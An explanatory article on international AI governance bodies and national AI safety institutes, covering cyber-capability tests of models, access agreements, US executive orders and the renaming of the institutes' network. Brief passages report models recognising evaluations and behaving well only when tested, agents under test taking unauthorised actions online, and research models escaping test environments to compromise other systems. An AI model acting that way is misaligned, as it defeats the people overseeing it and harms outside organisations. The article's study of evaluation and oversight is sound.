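# International bodies on AI risk management and their work with national AI safety institutes

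## The international bodies, the national institutes and the basic terms

Several kinds of international organisation publish guidance on managing and measuring the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G7 group of industrial democracies and the United Nations are intergovernmental bodies, whose members are governments. Others are standards bodies, panels of scientists, or multi-stakeholder groups, which bring together companies, researchers, civil society and sometimes governments. These organisations are mainly concerned with frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available.

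Much of the technical knowledge behind this guidance comes from national institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Institutes from nine countries and the European Union work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025.

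### One model, tested for cyberattacks

In July 2026 AISI and CAISI tested how well Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could carry out cyberattacks. This was an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from two set-ups.

The first, ExploitBench, is a public set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and never reached the most severe stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The second, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.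 Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. It finished the whole path in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network.

Scores like these depend on how much effort testers put into capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do at its best. The two institutes had the American models' safeguards switched off, because testers learn little about a model's ability to attack if it refuses to try. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. AISI found in 2026 that measured capability also changes when an AI agent is allowed to use more computing power.

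The test network was also easier to attack than a real one because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route in that its builders had planted. That last difference is now much less reassuring. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a newer simulated network, Zero Energy, with no planted route. Both OpenAI models beat it with their cyber safeguards disabled, and Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that it was the hardest such network the institute had built.

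An evaluation is one part of risk management, the repeated work of identifying, analysing, reducing and monitoring risks, and of assigning responsibility for them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide the work into four parts, and hacking shows what each involves:

- Identification: the developer works out who might use the model to attack whom, and by what steps.
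- Analysis and evaluation: testers measure the model, and the developer compares the result with a level of risk it has decided it can accept.
- Mitigation: the developer vets users, blocks certain requests, monitors use or releases the model in stages.
- Governance: the company settles who may stop a release, who reports incidents and how staff can raise concerns.

The test result informs a narrow decision about whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. Deciding what to do next is part of risk management, and companies' policies differ. OpenAI's safety framework, as of early 2026, required security controls and safeguards for a model rated "High" for cyber capability, while Meta's barred the release of any model rated "High". Developers also define these levels differently. Bengio and colleagues add that there is no established way to check a developer's judgement of acceptable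 risk before release.

The timing of a test limits what it can change. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run a copy, by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July, so this was not pre-deployment testing, which takes place before the developer releases a model. Moonshot could still vet users and stage access on its own service, but not on copies that other people run. The result was still useful to governments and companies with networks to defend, as a warning about what attackers would soon have. The French institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to start by asking which decision a test will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step.

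### What each body produces

These bodies are easier to tell apart by what they produce than by their names. *Decoding AI Governance*, published jointly by Microsoft and the multi-stakeholder group Partnership on AI, arranges governance texts in a stack. Declarations at the top give the reasons for governing AI, legislation in the middle defines what needs governing, and technical standards at the bottom specify how to do it. Scientific reports and test results fit less neatly because they supply facts that people drafting texts at any level can use.

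| Body | Members | Main product | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Governments of 38 countries | AI Principles; questionnaire for companies | Voluntary |
| G7 | Seven governments and the EU | 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | Voluntary |
| ISO and IEC | National standards organisations | International technical standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |
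| CEN and CENELEC | European national standards organisations | European technical standards to support the EU's AI Act | Voluntary, though following them can help prove compliance |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states | Treaty on AI, human rights and democracy; method for assessing risks to rights | The treaty binds states that ratify it; the method is guidance |
| UNESCO | Governments of nearly all countries | Recommendation on AI ethics; ethical impact assessment | Voluntary |
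| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts; advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations | Review of the science on capabilities and risks | None |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all UN regions | Annual scientific report | None |
| The Network | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | Testing guidance and joint tests | None |
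| Industry and mixed groups | Companies, sometimes with researchers and civil society | Shared testing methods and good practice | Voluntary |
| AI summits | Invited governments and companies | Declarations and company pledges | Political commitment |

The hacking example shows how the bodies' work differs. Under the OECD's principles, AI systems should be robust and secure. Organisations use its questionnaire, the Hiroshima reporting framework, to report how they apply the G7's code of conduct, including on testing. A standards committee writes the procedure that a company must follow and document. An assessor using the Council of Europe's method would ask whose rights an attack might harm, and how badly. The scientists' reports cover how far models' hacking ability has advanced across the field. The Network's guidance covers which settings to use in a test, what to log and how to score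 the results.

### Binding law, voluntary guidance and technical standards

A binding law creates duties that a regulator or court can enforce. The EU's AI Act, for example, obliges the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Voluntary guidance recommends a practice, but a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

A technical standard is a document agreed in a recognised standards body that sets requirements or guidance for products or processes. It is usually voluntary, but its wording is precise enough for someone to check whether a company has met it. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product or organisation meets a standard or a legal requirement. Laws can also give standards legal weight. Under EU product law, a company that follows a European standard formally recognised by the Commission is presumed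 to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The company may prove compliance another way, but it must then persuade the authorities itself.

Voluntary texts can matter even without such a link, partly because they put promises on the public record. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers pledged to publish frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. Outsiders can compare a published threshold with what the company later does.

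Lawmakers can also turn a voluntary practice into a duty. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish frameworks of this kind. In the EU, companies may sign a voluntary code of practice to help them meet the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and more than two dozen had done so by December 2025. Partnership on AI uses "anchor" for a text that others build on and "hook" for a text that builds on an anchor. Its example of an anchor is the Hiroshima reporting framework.

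None of this shows that voluntary texts make AI safer. Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence that current risk management practices work in the real world, partly because there is so little incident reporting. Political attention to voluntary texts can also fade. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the Hiroshima reporting framework was updated in May 2026, but the G7 leaders' texts in June left out the Hiroshima process entirely. Binding law can be delayed, though. The same summer, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. A voluntary text that companies already follow may do more in a given year than a law whose main duties have not yet taken effect.

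### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

- May 2019: OECD members and several other countries adopt the OECD AI Principles.
- November 2021: UNESCO's member states adopt a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence.
- October 2023: The G7 issues its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, part of the "Hiroshima process".
- November 2023: Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, commission a scientific report on AI.
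- December 2023: ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI.
- May 2024: Sixteen developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force, with duties that start in stages.
- September 2024: The Council of Europe opens its AI treaty for signature.
- November 2024: National institutes found the Network.
- January 2025: The first full *International AI Safety Report* appears.
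- February 2025: The OECD launches the Hiroshima reporting framework.
- February 2025: The UK declines to sign the Paris summit's declaration, citing too little practical clarity on global governance, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.
- July 2025: The European Commission publishes the code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- December 2025: The Network takes its present name, with the UK as coordinator, as UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records.
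- February 2026: The second *International AI Safety Report* appears, and India hosts the AI Impact Summit.
- June 2026: G7 leaders meet AI executives at Évian, France.
- July 2026: All 193 UN member states meet in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the UN scientific panel presents its first report.
- July 2026: Twenty-nine countries sign an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.
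- July 2026: The Network completes its first guidance document on best practice.
- November 2026: Leaders and company heads sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

### How the institutes and the international bodies connect

International bodies and national AI safety institutes need each other for different reasons. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes that the Network offer other forums technical expertise and speed, and gain legitimacy and broader membership in return. The Network has ten members, compared with the UN's 193. In practice, the connection between the two sides takes four forms.

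National institutes supply evidence. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compiled two years of the institute's model tests in a form outsiders can use. AISI also shares the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report* with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and coordinated the 2024 interim edition. AISI staff organise the work, but an independent writing team has full discretion over the content.

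The Network drafts methods for evaluating AI models. In February 2026 it set out eight points of agreement in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, including that testers should state their objective in advance and report how they elicited a model's capabilities. Fuller guidance followed in July, building on NIST AI 800-2, a document from the American standards agency that houses CAISI. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the intended readers as third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test a model but neither develop nor use it.

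Institutes also run tests together. Two of them worked on the Kimi K3 assessment, and the same two tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024. In 2025, a larger group tried out methods for testing AI agents, using tasks on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information.

Finally, institutes carry out tasks that political leaders set. The scientific report began this way at Bletchley Park. The latest example, the Paris Call, is looser. Its signatories "recognize the role" that the Network can play in making evaluation methods and results more comparable between countries, but they set it no deadline and promise it no money (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The United States, whose institute is among the Network's most active testers, did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

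## What national institutes may do and how they get access to models

Most national institutes, including AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, can test a frontier model before release only if its developer agrees. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can legally demand information and access, but its powers mostly apply once a model is on the European market.

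| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Main task | Testing and research on serious risks | Testing, mainly for national security, and work on standards | Enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
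| Can it demand access to a model? | No | No | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| Can it make a developer withdraw a model? | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |
| Published size | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | More than 125 staff in 2025 |

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American institute's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. Most of the leading developers are American, so the institute closest to them has a much smaller budget.

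### New names and missions in London and Washington

AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Ministers created it without an act of Parliament, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its mission towards national security, which left bias and discrimination outside its scope.

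Without a statute, AISI cannot compel a company to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block a release. If a developer refuses to share a model, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. A proposed Frontier AI Bill would make evaluations mandatory, but Parliament had not passed it by early 2026. In November, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) still described an institute that relies on companies' goodwill.

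CAISI also began as a "safety institute", under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, and its revised mission put more weight on national security, innovation and American competitiveness, according to Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and by October CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its agreements with companies and most of its test reports carry the older name.

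Its leadership has also been unstable. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

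Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others expect the move to make the centre more prominent and perhaps better funded. Outsiders will struggle to tell who is right, because the centre has stopped publishing its research. In August, weeks after the Kimi K3 assessment appeared, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped.

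### The EU AI Office's legal powers

The AI Act places duties on all developers of general-purpose models, and heavier duties on those whose models carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

The AI Office checks compliance on the Commission's behalf. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the model through an API or to its source code. The Commission can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing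 access.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. The Act's high-risk rules, which were postponed that same summer, are a different part of the law.

The Act does not require the AI Office to approve a model before its release, so the Office could not have demanded the unreleased models that AISI, which has no legal powers, has tested. The EU's voluntary code of practice covers outside testing but asks only for "appropriate" access and does not define the word (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

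### Smaller and newer institutes

The other institutes mostly do research, write guidance and take part in joint tests. Japan's opened in February 2024 and is part of a government agency for information technology. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. South Korea's opened in November 2024 within a state electronics research institute. The country's AI Basic Act now gives it a statutory basis, though the science ministry enforces the act. Canada's institute, which shares the acronym CAISI with the US centre, started the same month with C$50 million over five years.

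France set up INESIA in early 2025 to coordinate existing bodies, including its cybersecurity agency, without creating a new legal entity. India's institute, announced in January 2025, spreads its work across universities and other partners and does not belong to the Network. Australia announced an institute in November 2025. Wählisch counts Kenya among the countries with an institute.

A country can have an institute and still be unable to test frontier models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, rated the readiness of 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Most did fairly well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical evaluation and on verifying that companies comply. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Public information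 excludes classified work, so the ratings may be too low for countries whose security agencies test models.

Germany is still designing its institute. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create DE-AISI, after a public debate about whether attackers could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos model against the financial system. Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing to host it. Wählisch thinks the mandate matters far more than the location. German opinion on the mandate is split. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants a research body that studies threats from frontier models to national security and technological sovereignty and has no role in regulation. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want the institute to also cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in areas such as employment, healthcare and policing.

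The government has also not settled what happens when the institute finds a serious threat. Some authority would need the power to demand a correction, and there would have to be rules on when to involve the federal cybersecurity office or the EU AI Office and when to tell the public.

### A pre-deployment test from agreement to publication

National institutes sign agreements with developers before testing their models. CAISI's predecessor signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI added three more developers in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By then, CAISI had renegotiated the first two agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The 2024 agreements promised access to each company's major new models before and after public release. They contained nothing on publishing the test results,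 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The developer then gives the testers access to the model. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that companies frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, like the American models in the Kimi K3 assessment. The depth of access varies. Testers may be limited to sending prompts and reading the answers, or they may get "white-box" access, which lets them examine the computations inside the model.

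Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators in general often get limited access, information and time, which can make their results less reliable. Shallow access is becoming a bigger problem because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would look safe to an evaluator who sees only its answers. Apollo Research (2026), itself a third-party evaluator, argues for white-box access for this reason.

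In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and checked how well its safeguards held up. CAISI's current agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Staff from across government can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives regular feedback. The testing itself also needs risk management. In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet while staff were not actively monitoring them.

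The testers report their findings to the developer, who decides what to do about them. NIST describes the hoped-for result as "voluntary product improvements". Neither CAISI nor AISI can require the developer to fix a problem or delay a release.

Publishing the results is the least settled step. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies can mention government testing in their reports on a model without disclosing what the testers found, how the company responded or whether the institute thought the response was adequate. AISI has been more open, publishing its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and results for individual models.

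Published results are still hard to check. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that evaluations of pre-release models remain largely inaccessible outside the laboratories. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems, no outsider could reproduce or verify what had happened.

### Executive Order 14409 and the 30-day window

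The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, known as Executive Order 14409, added a federal process alongside CAISI's agreements. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. It concerns cyber capabilities only, and it works in stages:

- Security agencies develop a classified benchmark for how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
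- Developers who choose to take part work with the government to find out whether a model they are building crosses the threshold.
- If it does, they give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore precede the release to selected partners, and the public release may come later. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes the conditions on the government's access, which include confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and safeguards against leaks by insiders. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

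CAISI's role under the order is unclear. CAISI holds the agreements with developers and has the testing record, but the order assigns the benchmark to the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Cyber Director and other security and White House officials. NIST, CAISI's parent, has a consulting role. BGR found that the signed version added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult, so CAISI's department has a consulting role too, but CAISI itself is assigned no task. Developers could not tell from the order whether a CAISI test would count towards the 30-day review or whether they faced two separate reviews. The Congressional Research Service lists the roles and resources for the technical work among the points the order leaves open.

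The White House's AI testing framework might explain what national institutes may do and how they get access to models, but it is not public. The White House finalised the framework on 3 August without releasing the text, the metrics or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). In October Reuters wrote that CAISI "plays a role" in the framework, but did not say what that role is.

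The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide which models cross it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, assess the evaluation standards, while security agencies keep the final decision. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers might decline to take part, that the threshold might cover too few models and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

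The arrangement may be less voluntary in practice than it is formally. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cited two people familiar with the matter who said the government was deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official responded that the government does not approve releases. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. After that, a company might hesitate to decline a voluntary review.

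### Seventeen days without early access for Britain

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "because they're American companies". According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

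The administration dropped the request in October, which The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted as a softer stance on international safety work. The interruption lasted 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. A new model's pre-release testing could easily fall within even so short a period.

AISI thus depends on the American government as well as on the companies. Powers like the AI Office's would have helped little, because the models in question were not yet on the market. A British law could in principle require access before a model is released in Britain, but a developer under pressure from the American government might then release its model there later, or not at all.

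### Whether goodwill weakens the findings

Wählisch argues that an institute without legal powers has a reason to soften its criticism of a company's current model, because it needs access to the next one and could lose it by being harsh. Private evaluators face the same problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* thinks evaluators' worry about losing model access if they speak out is a better criticism than the post's complaint about staff moving between evaluators and developers. Rost rates AISI as "failing" on the power to correct or halt a system, but "adequate" on accountability because it publishes so much. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's ratings.

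This is mainly an argument about incentives. Outsiders would find it very hard to detect a softened finding, particularly when the full results stay private, so a lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

Defenders of voluntary access can point to its results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of the agent's session, and that the company fixed them within one working day. Cooperation also gives testers things that are awkward to write into law, such as models without safeguards and quick answers from engineers. A company compelled to give access might provide only the minimum and have its lawyers handle any further requests.

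The record of fixes is good evidence that voluntary testing is worthwhile, but weaker evidence that it is enough, because it covers only the models companies chose to share and the flaws they chose to repair. The September episode also weakens the case for relying on goodwill alone, since access stopped for reasons unrelated to the quality of AISI's work.

Some remedies would not require full powers to compel developers. A government could require developers to disclose when they refuse a test, which would close the gap Rost identifies in Britain. Wählisch recommends that Germany give its institute stable funding, freedom to publish inconvenient findings and a formal way to refer findings to an authority that can act on them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI rely less on early access by helping private testing firms become trusted providers and researching ways to verify what AI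 agents do. In the United States, a bill before Congress would make pre-deployment evaluation mandatory for certain models, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Rost concludes that mandatory testing is necessary but not sufficient if a model can hide its capabilities, citing research in which frontier models recognised when they were being evaluated with nearly 80% accuracy.

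## How the network of institutes is run and how its purpose changed

National institutes first cooperated in pairs. In April 2024 the United States signed a memorandum with Britain on close collaboration between their institutes, and it opened a dialogue with the EU AI Office on building evaluation tools together. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out the case for a wider group, in which institutes could divide up research that each would otherwise duplicate and agree on definitions that intergovernmental texts lack. The G7's code of conduct, for example, calls for "robust" AI systems without defining the word technically.

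### From Seoul to San Francisco

Ten countries and the EU took the first step toward the network at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network". They said cooperation "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and creating evaluations jointly. The statement did not commit them to any of this, and CSIS pointed out that it defined no specific goals or mechanisms.

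Germany and Italy signed in Seoul, but the list of members that the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced in September 2024 left both out and added Kenya. France and Australia were founding members before either had set up an institute, because the Network also admits what its *Mission statement* (2024) calls "government mandated offices". Membership has not changed since the announcement.

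| Member | Body that represents it | Work it has led or contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Industry department at first; the government announced an institute in November 2025 | Research agenda on AI-generated content, with Canada |
| Canada | Government safety institute | The same research agenda; a 2026 paper on what evaluators should disclose |
| European Union | AI Office, a regulator within the Commission | 2024 statement on risk assessment, with the UK |
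| France | INESIA, which coordinates existing state bodies | 2026 paper on priorities when resources are short |
| Japan | Institute within a government IT agency | Took part in a 2025 side event with the OECD on the Hiroshima reporting framework |
| Kenya | Government safety institute | Fraud and phishing tasks for the third joint test |
| Singapore | University research centre | Leading roles in all three joint tests; a 2026 paper on testing whole AI systems |
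| South Korea | Institute within a state electronics research body | Follow-up test on data leaks, with Singapore |
| United Kingdom | AISI, part of a ministry | Cybersecurity strand of the third joint test; coordinator since December 2025 |
| United States | CAISI, part of NIST | First chair; joint lead of the first joint test; host in San Francisco and San Diego |

The AI Office can fine developers, while AISI depends on their goodwill, so a company might reasonably ask who else will see what it shows to one member. The mission statement leaves this to each institute, since members plan to share results from their national evaluations only "as appropriate".

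### How the members work together

The Network has no treaty. Its founding texts express intentions, and the members qualified most of the plans in their mission statement with phrases such as "where appropriate". They had intended to discuss governance, structure and how often to meet when they gathered in San Francisco, but the mission statement they issued there settles none of these. It also does not create a secretariat, a common budget or a procedure for admitting new members.

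Money comes from individual governments and foundations. At the launch, funders committed more than $11 million to research on the risks of synthetic content (text, images and other material generated by AI). NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists $3.8 million from the United States through its aid agency, $1.8 million a year for four years from South Korea, about $1.4 million a year from Australia, and $3 million from the Knight Foundation. It also lists smaller amounts from the Omidyar Network and from a safety fund backed by AI developers. The funders made these pledges separately and did not pay into a Network fund.

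One member coordinates the network in place of a secretariat. The United States was the first chair, and the UK took over in December 2025 with the title of Network Coordinator. Other members volunteer to lead particular pieces of work. For example, the EU AI Office coordinated the 2024 statement on risk assessment with the UK, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024).

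The network now tends to draw its topics from disagreements at the previous meeting. In San Diego the members listed points they agreed on and questions they could not settle, such as how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be. The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France then each published a paper in their own name on one of the open questions. This lets one institute go further than the others without delaying the joint text.

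Members seem to decide by consensus, although the founding documents contain no voting rule. The best evidence is that a July 2025 proposal to rename the Network failed because some members opposed it. Smaller groups can still go ahead without the rest. For example, after the third joint test showed that AI agents handle sensitive data poorly even when nobody is attacking them, Singapore and South Korea examined the problem in 12 routine office tasks. They describe this work in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026).

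The members are formally equal but differ greatly in influence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined published records of each member's role in the three joint tests. The institutes that led a test also ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran models in at least one test, but there is no record of Canada or Kenya doing so. Kenya first annotated answers in Kiswahili and later designed new tasks, which a lead institute ran and scored with its own tools.

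Canada is grouped with Kenya, which suggests that national wealth does not fully explain the countries' roles. Adan and colleagues cannot tell from the documents whether either country chose its role or had to accept it. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one strand of the work.

### Six meetings in under two years

- San Francisco, November 2024: The ten members adopted the mission statement, with research, testing, guidance and inclusion as their four areas of work. They also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multi-stakeholder, iterative and reproducible, and they released the results of their first joint test.
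- Paris, February 2025: The members met during the AI Action Summit, as the Australian Department of Industry's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* records. The main product was the second joint test.
- Vancouver, July 2025: The members published the third joint test and a research agenda on AI-generated content. They agreed to keep working together despite diverging national policies, but not to change the name. The Australian Department of Industry lists representatives of nine members, including the United States; Kenya is missing from the list.
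- San Diego, December 2025: The members confirmed the new name and the UK's role, and worked out the points of agreement on evaluation that they published in February.
- New Delhi, February 2026: The members planned to compare lessons, try out their approaches on real uses of AI and set priorities. AISI's later account of the Network's work lists no decisions from this meeting.
- Seoul, July 2026: The members marked the completion of their first guidance document and chose further best practice as their next subject, with particular attention to AI agents.

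Only the meetings in Paris and New Delhi coincided with summits of political leaders. In Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul, the members met alongside the machine-learning research conferences ICML and NeurIPS, which many of the people who design evaluations were already attending. Meeting there suits a group writing technical guidance, but ministers, who would have to find money or change the law, are less likely to attend.

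### The change of name

Both the British and the American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names by June 2025. *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes* (Yoo, 2025) reported speculation about where the Network was heading before its members met. After the meeting, the head of the South Korean institute told Yoo that members had discussed a new name to match the British and American ones, and that some had refused (*AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, Yoo, 2025). He also said that the UK would take over the leadership from the United States after November.

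Five months later, the objections had gone, and the UK government announced in December that "Measurement, Evaluation and Science" had replaced "Safety Institutes" in the Network's name. It attributed the change to the group's "long-term priorities" and the pace of AI development, and ministers stressed that people will adopt AI only if they trust it. The government did not explain what had changed the objectors' minds.

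These reasons explain an interest in measurement but not the removal of the word "safety". Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the American institute, had already made the argument about trust before the Network's launch, when she told CSIS that "safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation". The 2025 announcement kept her links between trust, adoption and innovation but left out the link between safety and trust. The most likely explanation is that two of the most active members had already dropped the word at home, though no member has publicly confirmed that this was the reason.

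*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) links the renaming of the two institutes to the change in the summits' names over the same period, from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. The paper acknowledges that each change had its own cause, but argues that together they shift public attention away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release.

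The Network's work has moved in a similar direction. In 2024 two of its three main topics were synthetic content and risk assessment, and the members wanted a shared scientific basis for assessing risks. By early 2026 they were writing mostly about how to run an evaluation well. They left open whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Some participants noted that evaluators often measure performance on public benchmarks without one.

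The Network's purpose has narrowed, but its work can still be useful for safety. An institute testing whether a model can help someone attack a power company needs sound methods for eliciting and scoring the model's abilities, whatever the Network is called. But the shared commitment to say which risks matter and how serious they are has weakened, so governments and companies that use the Network's methods now have to judge this for themselves.

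### The dispute over American participation

Critics think the change goes beyond the Network's name. Rost argues that the Network "has frayed" because the United States withdrew from joint testing, and that its coordinating function is now "increasingly nominal".

Shortly before the Paris summit, the Trump administration cancelled the trips of staff from the American institute, according to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). The United States is also not among the nine participants named in the report of the third joint test, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). The country closest to most of the leading developers thus missed the exercise on AI agents, which members have since made their priority. It then handed over the network's leadership, and none of the three papers that accompanied the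 2026 guidance came from CAISI.

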